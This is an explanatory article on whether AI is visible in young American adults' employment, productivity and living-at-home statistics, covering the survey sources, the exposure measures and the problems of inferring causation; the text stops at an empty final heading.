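# Is AI visible in the employment, income and living arrangements of young American adults?

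## The question and the statistics that could answer it

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code on request. They came into wide use in the United States after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since looked for their effects on jobs and pay. Much of that work concerns young adults, roughly ages 18 to 34. Payroll records show weak employment among workers in their early twenties in the occupations where language models can do the most. About one in three Americans aged 18 to 34 lived with their parents in 2025, according to Carbonaro's *Map shows where most adults are living with their parents* (2026). It is much harder to establish whether AI caused either of these.

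### From AI use to the parental home

Before AI can affect when young people move out, firms have to use it, and that use has to change how much each worker produces. Employers then have to hire more or fewer beginners as a result, and that change in hiring has to affect young people's pay and debts.

Any of these steps can fail or have the opposite effect. A firm whose staff produce more per hour may need fewer of them, or it may cut its prices and sell so much more that it needs extra people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that the outcome depends partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. A graduate who misses one job may find another at similar pay. Many people with steady jobs live with their parents because of housing costs. Carbonaro puts home prices more than 30 percent above their level of seven years earlier and mortgage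 rates above 7 percent. *Why Are More Young Adults Living with Their Parents?* (Center for Retirement Research, 2026) lists explanations ranging from housing costs to smartphones that keep children closer to their parents.

Most research on AI and hiring covers ages 22 to 25, while most research on living with parents covers ages 25 to 34. Many in the older group found their first job before ChatGPT existed.

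### Why beginners might lose first, or gain most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest one reason AI might hurt entry-level workers. AI may be better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from a textbook, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, and new graduates bring mostly codified knowledge. Junior roles also involve a lot of routine research, analysis and writing, and AI can now do much of it, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 research review from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

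The same review describes experiments that point the other way. In a large call center, an AI assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average and by about 30 percent among novices and less-skilled agents. Highly skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished tasks 56 percent faster, and the less experienced gained most. If a beginner with an AI tool can do nearly what a veteran does, beginners become better value for employers. But less-skilled entrepreneurs in Kenya who received an AI assistant earned less than those without one, because they tended to follow generic advice that did not fit their business.

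These experiments measure people who are already doing the work, so they do not show whether employers will keep hiring beginners. AI can raise a beginner's output and still reduce the number of openings. For example, a call center whose novices resolve 30 percent more issues an hour may need fewer novices to handle the same number of issues. Employment statistics are needed to find out whether hiring has changed.

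### Three rates that can disagree

In an invented population of 100 young people, 70 have jobs, 10 have no job and are looking for one, and 20 are neither working nor looking, perhaps because they study full time. The unemployment rate is the 10 job seekers as a share of the 80 people who are working or looking, or 12.5 percent. The participation rate is the share of the whole population that is working or looking, here 80 percent. The employment rate is the share of the whole population with a job, here 70 percent.

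Now five of the ten jobless people stop looking for work. The unemployment rate falls to 5 out of 75, or 6.7 percent, which looks like an improvement. Participation falls to 75 percent. The employment rate stays at 70 percent, because nobody has gained or lost a job.

Unemployment figures can miss a hiring slowdown. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, looked for AI's effects in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, but many young jobseekers have none. Others may leave the labor force and so not count as unemployed. The employment rate does reflect their lack of work, but it also falls when more young people go to graduate school, which isn't necessarily a sign of distress.

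### Four sources, each with a blind spot

Most of the evidence comes from four sources. The first is the CPS. The second is the American Community Survey (ACS), a larger yearly household survey by the Census Bureau. The third is the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which are Census Bureau counts of jobs, hires and separations (job endings for any reason), drawn from employers' administrative records. The fourth is a sample of payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms.

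| Source | Frequency | Shows occupation | Shows hiring | Shows who lives with parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Monthly | Yes | Only by linking a person's answers across months | Yes |
| ACS | Yearly | Yes | No | Yes |
| QWI | Quarterly | No, industry only | Yes | No |
| ADP sample | Monthly | Yes | Yes | No |

The two sources that record hiring best have no information about living arrangements, so researchers can't use them to tell whether young people who miss out on a job end up living with their parents.

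**The CPS** is fast and covers the whole country, but its sample is small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the national unemployment rate had to change by 0.21 percentage point in September 2025 for the change to be statistically significant. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations are a small part of that sample, so chance alone can move their figures much further. Brookings, a think tank, notes in a review that this limits what the survey can show about narrow age groups. Even for workers of all ages, Anthropic estimated that its comparison could detect an extra rise in unemployment among exposed workers only if it reached about one percentage point.

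The CPS also has no data for October 2025, because the federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12. Employers can look up an old payroll, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not interview households about a past month, as Wiseman reported for the Associated Press. Rodgers, in *A Missing Piece*, calls October the only gap in the public monthly series since January 1976. The CPS interviews the same addresses for four months, pauses for eight and returns for four more, so the gap broke the links between interviews that researchers use to see who started a new job. The survey's education supplement also usually runs in October. When interviewing resumed in November, only 64.0 percent of households responded, a record low. The Bureau based its 2025 annual averages on eleven months of data and warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

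**The ACS** can describe smaller groups, but its data come out late. In August 2026 the Census Bureau still had no release date for the 2025 figures because it was assessing a new Commerce Department order on how agencies protect respondents' privacy, according to a letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users. The Census Bureau (2026) later set the release for October 29.

Changes to the survey also complicate comparisons between years. The Census Bureau weights each respondent to represent many people, so that the totals match its population estimates. For 2024 it changed how it estimates immigration, which added about 5 million people to the total, according to its *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates*. The count of young adults living with their parents could therefore have risen in 2024 even if no one's behavior changed, and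 the Bureau advises users to compare percentages instead. *Census Bureau Sets Oct. 29 Release for 2025 American Community Survey* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey had new or modified questions on education, the labor force and the household roster, which lists who lives at an address. These changes could explain part of any shift in living arrangements between 2024 and 2025.

Annual income figures mostly come from a yearly CPS supplement, which reached about 89,000 households in 2026. They have a similar problem with weights. The Bureau planned to recalculate its 2024 estimates with newer population figures to make them comparable with the 2025 estimates, according to *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls*.

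**The QWI** come close to a full count of private jobs, which removes most of the sampling problem, but they don't record occupation. A law firm's receptionist and its junior lawyers fall into the same cell, so a researcher has to guess how exposed an industry is from the mix of occupations it usually employs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, do this for detailed industries in each state. They caution that the data cannot distinguish a young worker's first job from a later job change. The QWI are also published after a long delay. Meng and Chen's November 2026 paper used CPS data through September 2026 but could use QWI data only through the end of 2025.

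**The ADP sample** is both current and detailed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026, with age and job title. But firms choose whether to buy ADP's services, and the sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing, wholesale trade and AI-exposed occupations, while underrepresenting retail and restaurants. The researchers kept only full-time workers at firms present in every month, which excludes companies that opened or failed during the period. Job titles were missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same workers' other records.

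### How an exposure score works

None of these sources records whether AI could do a given job, so researchers attach an exposure score to each occupation. The studies by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Anthropic, and Meng and Chen all draw on a score from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The score starts from O\*NET, a government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the model GPT-4 judged how much time a language model could save on these tasks.

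A task scores 1 if a language model on its own could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It scores 0.5 if that saving would need extra software built on top of the model, since this takes further investment. Everything else scores 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and tasks that O\*NET lists as core count twice.

Suppose an occupation has four core tasks, each with a weight of 2, and two supplementary tasks, each with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 10. A model alone could halve the time on two core tasks, which adds 4 points. It could do the same for a third core task only with extra software, which adds 1 point. The remaining tasks add nothing, so the score is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by score and often divide them into five groups, called exposure quintiles, with the fifth the most exposed.

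Eloundou and colleagues list many of the method's weaknesses. They call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Their raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations, and barbers received a fairly high exposure score. Human and GPT-4 ratings agreed only about two-thirds of the time on this scale. The score also does not distinguish between a tool that helps a worker and one that replaces the worker, and it reflects what models could do in early 2023.

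Measures of observed use start from what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and sorts them into automation, where the model does the task, and augmentation, where it assists a person. Anthropic then combined this with the older score. The combined measure counts a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. Meng and Chen stress that this half weight, which reflects a human staying involved, is unrelated to the half weight in the older score, which reflects software that somebody would have to build.

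The gap between possible and actual use is wide. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent. Approving drug refills has the maximum exposure score of 1, yet Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use. The choice of measure therefore changes which workers a study treats as affected. Observed use is also a biased measure, because Claude's records don't include firms' use of other companies' models.

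### What would have happened without AI

The claim that AI reduced hiring compares actual hiring with a counterfactual, what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. When COVID-19 arrived, unemployment jumped within weeks and the cause was obvious, but the effects of a slower change can be hard to distinguish from the effects of business cycles and trade policy. Researchers therefore use a group that AI should have affected less as a stand-in for the counterfactual.

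Suppose exposed occupations employed 100 young workers in late 2022 and 95 in 2026, while other occupations went from 100 to 105. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the second change (+5) from the first (−5) and gives −10, because exposed occupations would employ 105 young workers if they had kept pace with the others. The subtraction cancels out a general slowdown that hits both groups equally. It also cancels out any effect of AI that hits both groups equally, so the method can miss a real effect. It can exaggerate an effect if young people who cannot find exposed jobs take other jobs instead, because each of them then counts as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

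Some shocks unrelated to AI particularly affect exposed occupations. A triple difference is meant to remove their effect by making the same comparison for older workers and subtracting the result. If the gap is minus 10 for young workers and minus 2 for older ones, the triple difference is minus 8. This works only if the other shocks affect young and old workers equally. A general hiring freeze hurts young workers more, because beginners need to be hired while most older workers already have jobs.

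The best warning sign that something else may be responsible is a pre-trend, a gap that opened before the supposed cause. If exposed jobs were already falling behind in early 2022, ChatGPT cannot have started the trend. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Exposed occupations also differ from the rest in ways that could help explain a gap. Anthropic found that just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. Employers may also have over-hired more for exposed jobs during the pandemic, or those jobs may be easier to do from home.

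The estimated effect also depends on how the data are weighted. Using a triple difference on national totals from the CPS, Meng and Chen found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell about 12 percent in relative terms, although the absolute number of such jobs hardly changed. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the estimate shrank to about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

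## How far AI is used at work and whether productivity figures show it

Studies of AI and jobs usually date the start of any effect to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but most firms took much longer to use AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023 only 3.7 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By the start of November 2026, about 25 percent used it somewhere in the business, according to Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, though part of that rise comes from changes in the question.

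### How many firms and workers use AI

The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A plumbing firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could fairly answer no. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that on November 17 the Bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions". The share answering yes jumped from about 10 percent to more than 17 percent.

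Kent Applied shows use still growing under the new wording, from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 20.6 percent in May 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October. Then the Bureau changed the question again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The first two readings with that term were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference. The 2025 change matters more for research, because anyone who used the Census series to date AI's arrival in an industry would find a false surge in November 2025.

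Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys through early October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Use also varies by industry. In May, 39.7 percent of information businesses and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, but only about 14 percent of retailers did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Many people in their early twenties work in retail.

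Because of these differences in size, the share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers whose employer uses it. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and one has 110. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, 20 percent of firms use it, but those two employ 60 percent of the workers. Using Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

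Surveys of individuals give higher figures. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 41 percent in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The employment-weighted Census figure is 32 percent, even though it presumably includes many people who work at AI-using firms but don't use AI themselves. Some workers probably use chatbots that their employer hasn't bought or doesn't know about. The two surveys also cover somewhat different groups of workers.

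The highest figures come from less representative groups or from surveys of executives. More than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, an expense-management company, paid for AI in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But SIEPR points out that Ramp's customers lean toward technology firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve review that found good reasons to favor the Census figures, since the Census Bureau samples from a national list of businesses. It also found that much of the disagreement between surveys disappears once they are weighted by employment.

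In all these figures, a firm or worker counts as a user no matter how little they use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Business surveys also cannot show whether a firm's AI users are beginners or managers, so they provide little evidence about young workers.

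### What AI does for individual workers

The call-center study described earlier, in which novices gained most, is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from 2023 and tested a tool that helped a human agent, while current systems can do far more of a task on their own. The company also gave agents the tool at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those still waiting rather than running a randomized trial.

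Gains elsewhere vary a lot. SIEPR describes a study in which programmers' gains ranged from 10 to 30 percent depending on the firm, well below the gain in the GitHub Copilot experiment. AI tools helped young lawyers draft contracts faster. Doctors who used AI to take notes saved only a little time and had to check the notes for mistakes.

More recent field studies look at how AI changes whole teams and working days. Brookings cites a 2025 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved collaboration and helped people work across departmental boundaries. It also cites a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who found that people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer hours and were less satisfied. A worker who produces 10 percent more by working 10 percent longer is no more productive per hour. One study in the Brookings review found that AI slowed software developers down.

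Brookings notes that the firms using AI so far are early adopters, and they may have adopted it because they had the most to gain. These studies could therefore overstate what an average firm would get from the same tool. But the tools keep improving, so results from older models could understate what AI can do now.

### From time saved to national productivity

A large gain on one task can have a small effect on the whole economy. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

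*share of work that AI can speed up × time saved on that work × rate of use = share of all working hours saved*

Suppose AI can speed up tasks that take 25 percent of working time, saves 20 percent of the time when people use it, and is used for 40 percent of the work where it would help. Then 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.02, so workers nationwide save 2 percent of their hours. If they use the saved time to produce more at the same rate, output per hour rises by about 2 percent. That is about half a percentage point a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared.

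The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these invented cases show.

| Share of work AI can speed up | Time saved | Rate of use | Hours saved nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The rate of use here is the share of suitable work that people do with AI. It is lower than the share of workers who ever use AI, because household surveys count even someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user.

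The formula also assumes that saved time becomes extra output. If an analyst finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour chatting, paid hours and output both stay the same. Other steps can also hold up the work, as when a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but still waits a week for the client to sign it. The formula can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out new products and services that would not exist without AI.

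On average, the executives in *Firm Data on AI* predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

### What the productivity figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of business output by an index of hours worked. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The yearly figure is more informative because quarterly growth varies widely, with rates of 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1 percent in the second.

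Output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since then it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the slower rate had continued, output per hour would now be about 4.5 percent lower. But 2.2 percent is close to the average of 2.1 percent since 1947, so growth has returned to normal after a weak period.

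The timing of productivity growth does not fit AI especially well. Three of the nearly seven years since the end of 2019 came before ChatGPT's release. In the business sector, including farms, productivity grew faster in 2024 (3.0 percent) than in 2025 (2.2 percent), although more firms were using AI in 2025.

The better argument for an AI effect is that output has grown while hours have barely changed. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, wrote that the same pattern in the second quarter could be an early sign of AI raising productivity. Reuters suggested that strong productivity might explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter while the economy grew quickly. AI would produce this pattern if it let firms sell more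 without hiring, but several other causes would produce it too.

The business cycle can also raise productivity. When sales pick up, firms can often serve more customers with the staff they already have, particularly if they hired too many people during the pandemic. Output per hour then rises without any new technology. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent annual rate in the third quarter, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

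AI investment could also raise productivity without changing how most people work. Rainey reports that business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter. National output includes new data centers and their software, whether or not office workers get more done as a result. Many of the chips are imported, which reduces the effect because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. Once a data center opens, it can sell a lot of computing with few staff, which also raises average output per hour. These gains are an effect of AI, but they don't reduce the work available to a junior accountant.

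An AI effect of half a percentage point a year would also be hard to see because revisions to the productivity figures are large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. It did not change output, so measured productivity rose. Together with new fourth-quarter data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The productivity growth figure for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.6 to 4.9 percent in about a month, mainly because the government raised its estimate of economic growth.

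Hours may also be flat because fewer people are available to work, for example if immigration falls or more people retire. A smaller labor force can raise output per hour if firms respond by buying more equipment or dropping their least profitable work.

Weak hiring of beginners can raise average productivity. Suppose a team has nine experienced workers who each produce 100 units an hour and one beginner who produces 50, for an average of 95. If the beginner leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to 100, although no one is working faster. The effect on national figures would be small, since beginners do a small part of the country's work. But it means that rising productivity alongside weak youth employment doesn't prove that AI caused both.

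The case that AI is raising productivity would be stronger with evidence that productivity rose most in the industries that use AI most, and only after they adopted it. The quarterly productivity release covers a few broad sectors, such as manufacturing, so it can't be used to check this. AI may already be adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, but the national figures are also consistent with no effect.

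### Why the effect could come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but the productivity statistics." According to SIEPR, firms bought many personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable productivity gains did not arrive until the late 1990s. Firms first had to buy business software, retrain staff and reorganize their work.

Measured productivity can fall during this stage. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal jobs to redesign its work around AI. The other 95 produce 95 percent as much as before, but the firm still pays for 100 people's hours, so measured output per hour falls by 5 percent. The redesign is an investment, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output. Later the five return to normal work, and all 100 employees together produce 110 percent of the original amount. Economists call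 this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, after the shape it makes on a graph.

If AI is following the same path, it should be adding little to measured productivity now and may be reducing it, so the strong growth in 2026 would mostly have other causes. The limited use of AI within firms fits this account. The lag could be shorter for AI than it was for computers, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes without buying new machines, but retraining people and changing how departments work together may still take years.

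The J-curve is hard to test with national figures, because both weak growth (the dip) and strong growth (the later rise) would fit it. Data on individual firms could be a better test, since early adopters should first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them.

AI could affect young people before it raises productivity. An employer who expects to need fewer junior staff in two years can stop recruiting them now. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, though employees expected a small increase.

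### Why more productive beginners can mean more or fewer jobs

If AI raises the output of beginners, the effect on their jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent fall in price raises the amount sold by about 2 percent.

Suppose a service company has 100 beginners who each handle 10 cases an hour, or 1,000 in total. AI raises their output by 30 percent, to 13 cases an hour each. Wages are the only cost and stay the same, so each case becomes about 23 percent cheaper, and the company passes the whole saving on to its customers.

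| Elasticity of demand | Cases sold per hour | Beginners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 1,140 | 88 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,690 | 130 |

If output per beginner is multiplied by *A* and the elasticity of demand is *e*, the number of beginners needed is multiplied by *A* to the power of (*e* − 1). Employment falls when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. In practice, companies also pay for rent and equipment, and they may keep some of the savings as profit. Prices then fall by less, so demand has to respond more strongly to keep the same number of beginners in work.

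Demand for customer support probably rises little when support gets cheaper, since few people will contact their bank more often just because each call costs the bank less. People could find many new uses for cheaper software. SIEPR reports that in the year to mid-2026 online job postings for software developers grew faster than postings for other occupations, which would fit strong demand, but this does not show how many of the openings were for beginners.

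Even if total demand doesn't change, a firm may replace experienced workers with beginners. Suppose a beginner earns $20 an hour and handles 10 cases in that time, while a veteran earns $26 and handles 14. The veteran is cheaper, at about $1.86 a case compared with $2.00 for the beginner. If AI raises the beginner's output to 13 cases but doesn't change the veteran's, the beginner's cost falls to about $1.54 a case. The firm then has a reason to hire more beginners, at least until their wages rise.

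AI that helps beginners as an assistant could hurt them if it becomes able to handle cases without a person. A firm might then keep only its experienced workers, to deal with the cases that AI gets wrong.

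## Unemployment and employment rates of young adults

The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), even as more firms used AI. Unemployment is higher among people in their early twenties and recent college graduates, but it also fell for both groups between late 2025 and the fall of 2026.

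### Low unemployment with little job growth

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous 12 months. Unemployment can fall with so little job growth if the number of people who want to work barely grows. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, estimates that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are now enough to keep the unemployment rate steady.

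In the published figures, the labor force shrank from 171.5 million to 170.5 million over the year. Berger thinks this drop is mostly a statistical artifact rather than a million people giving up on finding work. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics switches to new population estimates without revising earlier months, so the figures for one November and the next are based on different estimates. In an experimental series that the Bureau publishes to correct for this, the labor force grew by 337,000, which is still slow compared with growth of more than a million the year before.

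The same break affects the national employment rate, which fell from 59.6 to 59.3 percent. The new weights probably explain much of the fall, because the rate has barely changed since they took effect in January.

Berger also found that almost all of the fall in unemployment was among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less. The national unemployment rate can therefore fall without it becoming any easier for a graduate who has been searching since spring to find work.

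### Ages 20 to 24 and 25 to 34

Rates by age appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-10. Selected unemployment indicators, seasonally adjusted* (2026).

| Unemployment rate, 2026 | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 20 to 24 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Ages 25 to 34 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Everyone 16 and over | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

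People in their early twenties always have higher unemployment than older workers because more of them are entering the labor force or changing jobs, so whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. In November 2025 the rate for ages 20 to 24 was 8.3 percent, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That was 3.8 percentage points above the national rate. By October 2026 the gap had narrowed to 3.4 points.

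This small improvement could easily be noise. The unemployment rate for ages 20 to 24 fell from 8.2 percent in December 2025 to 7.0 percent in January 2026, then rose to 7.4 percent in February. Real conditions rarely change that fast. Between June and October, the rate rose from 6.7 to 8.1 percent among men of this age and fell from 7.6 to 6.8 percent among women, with no obvious reason for the difference.

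The unemployment rate for people aged 25 to 34, the group covered by most research on living with parents, is close to the national rate. More than 95 percent of those in the labor force have jobs, so unemployment can directly explain only a small part of why people this age live with their parents.

ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when unemployment was unusually low. A comparison that starts then will find a rise in unemployment for most groups, whether or not AI affected them. National unemployment averaged 3.7 percent in 2019 and 8.1 percent in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. It fell to 3.6 percent in both 2022 and 2023, the lowest since 1969, then rose to 4.0 percent in 2024 and 4.3 percent in 2025.

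### Recent college graduates

The most widely quoted figures on young graduates come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, and its series goes back to 1990.

The unemployment rate of recent college graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 5.2 percent, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). A year earlier it had been 5.3 percent. Unemployment was much lower among all graduates aged 25 and over, at 2.4 percent in November 2026.

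The New York Fed also tracks underemployment, the share of graduates working in jobs that typically don't require a college degree. It identifies these jobs using survey data from O\*NET. The rate was 42.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 41.5 percent that Quartz (2026) reported for the first quarter. These jobs are not necessarily badly paid, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

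The recent improvement looks less encouraging when the two rates are combined. If the underemployment rate is a share of graduates with jobs, then out of every 1,000 recent graduates in the labor force, 943 had a job in the first quarter, and about 552 of those jobs required a degree. In the third quarter, 948 had a job, but only about 545 of those jobs required a degree. On these figures, all of the growth in employment came from jobs that don't require a degree. However, a difference of seven people in 1,000 is too small to prove much. High underemployment is also not new, since the rate was higher in 2017 than it is now, according to *Class of 2026* (2026), an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers.

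### When graduates lost their advantage

Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. Using 12-month averages of the New York Fed's data, Olson (2026) found in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that this reversed in early 2019. By June 2026, recent graduates' unemployment rate exceeded the average worker's by the widest margin on record. In the Upjohn Institute's *How is the job market for new college grads?* (2026), the economist Brad Hershbein dates the reversal to the start of the pandemic. The exact date is hard to determine because the two rates were so close at the time, but both estimates are well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

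AI therefore can't have caused the reversal, but it could have widened the gap afterward. Comparing the size of the gap at different times gives a rough idea of how much AI could have added to it.

| Period | Recent graduates | All workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% | 3.7% (2019 average) | −0.1 |
| Early 2023 | 4.0% | 3.6% (2023 average) | 0.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% | 4.5% (November) | 1.2 |
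| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.1 |

The comparison is crude because it sets single months and quarters against yearly averages. But it suggests that graduates' position worsened by about 0.5 point between 2019 and early 2023 and by another 0.7 point after that. AI cannot explain the first decline, which came too early. The timing of the second fits an AI effect, but whatever caused the first may have continued. The economist David Deming suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

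Hershbein says the focus on this gap is misleading. One problem is that the average worker is much older than a recent graduate and has had years to settle into a job, so the gap mixes the effect of having a degree with the effect of being young. Comparing young graduates with other young people avoids this problem, but the unemployment rate is a poor measure for that comparison.

### The case for using the employment rate

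Ozimek and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, agree that unemployment has risen more among recent graduates than among young workers without degrees. They argue that this gives a false picture, because many of those without degrees stopped looking for work and so dropped out of the unemployment figures. Young graduates, meanwhile, were participating at about the same rate as in mid-2023. There is a similar pattern over a longer period. Between 2006 and 2025 participation fell by 2.6 points among young people without degrees and by 0.8 point among young graduates, according to Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*

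An invented example shows how this can reverse the result. Each group has 100 people.

| | Working | Looking | Unemployment rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, before | 80 | 5 | 5.9% | 80% |
| Graduates, after | 78 | 7 | 8.2% | 78% |
| Non-graduates, before | 70 | 6 | 7.9% | 70% |
| Non-graduates, after | 67 | 6 | 8.2% | 67% |

The unemployment rate rose by more than two percentage points among graduates and barely changed among non-graduates, even though non-graduates lost more jobs. Two graduates lost jobs and kept looking for work, while the number of non-graduates looking for work stayed the same because some stopped looking.

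Ozimek and Goldschlag use the employment rate for ages 22 to 25, because the participation rate alone doesn't change when someone loses a job and starts looking for another. They find that the employment rate fell for those with and without degrees, if anything slightly more for those without. Both groups did worse than older workers.

Ozimek and Goldschlag also checked whether more young people had simply gone back to school. When they excluded everyone who was enrolled, the trends were nearly the same, though non-graduates looked a little worse relative to graduates. College enrollment at these ages was about where it had been three years earlier.

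They conclude that the real puzzle is why young people in general are falling behind, and that AI is unlikely to be the main explanation. AI might replace call center and data entry workers, but before ChatGPT these made up only 2.7 percent and 0.2 percent of employed people aged 22 to 25. Losing every one of those jobs would have cut employment at these ages by less than 3 percent.

### Whether similar declines rule out AI

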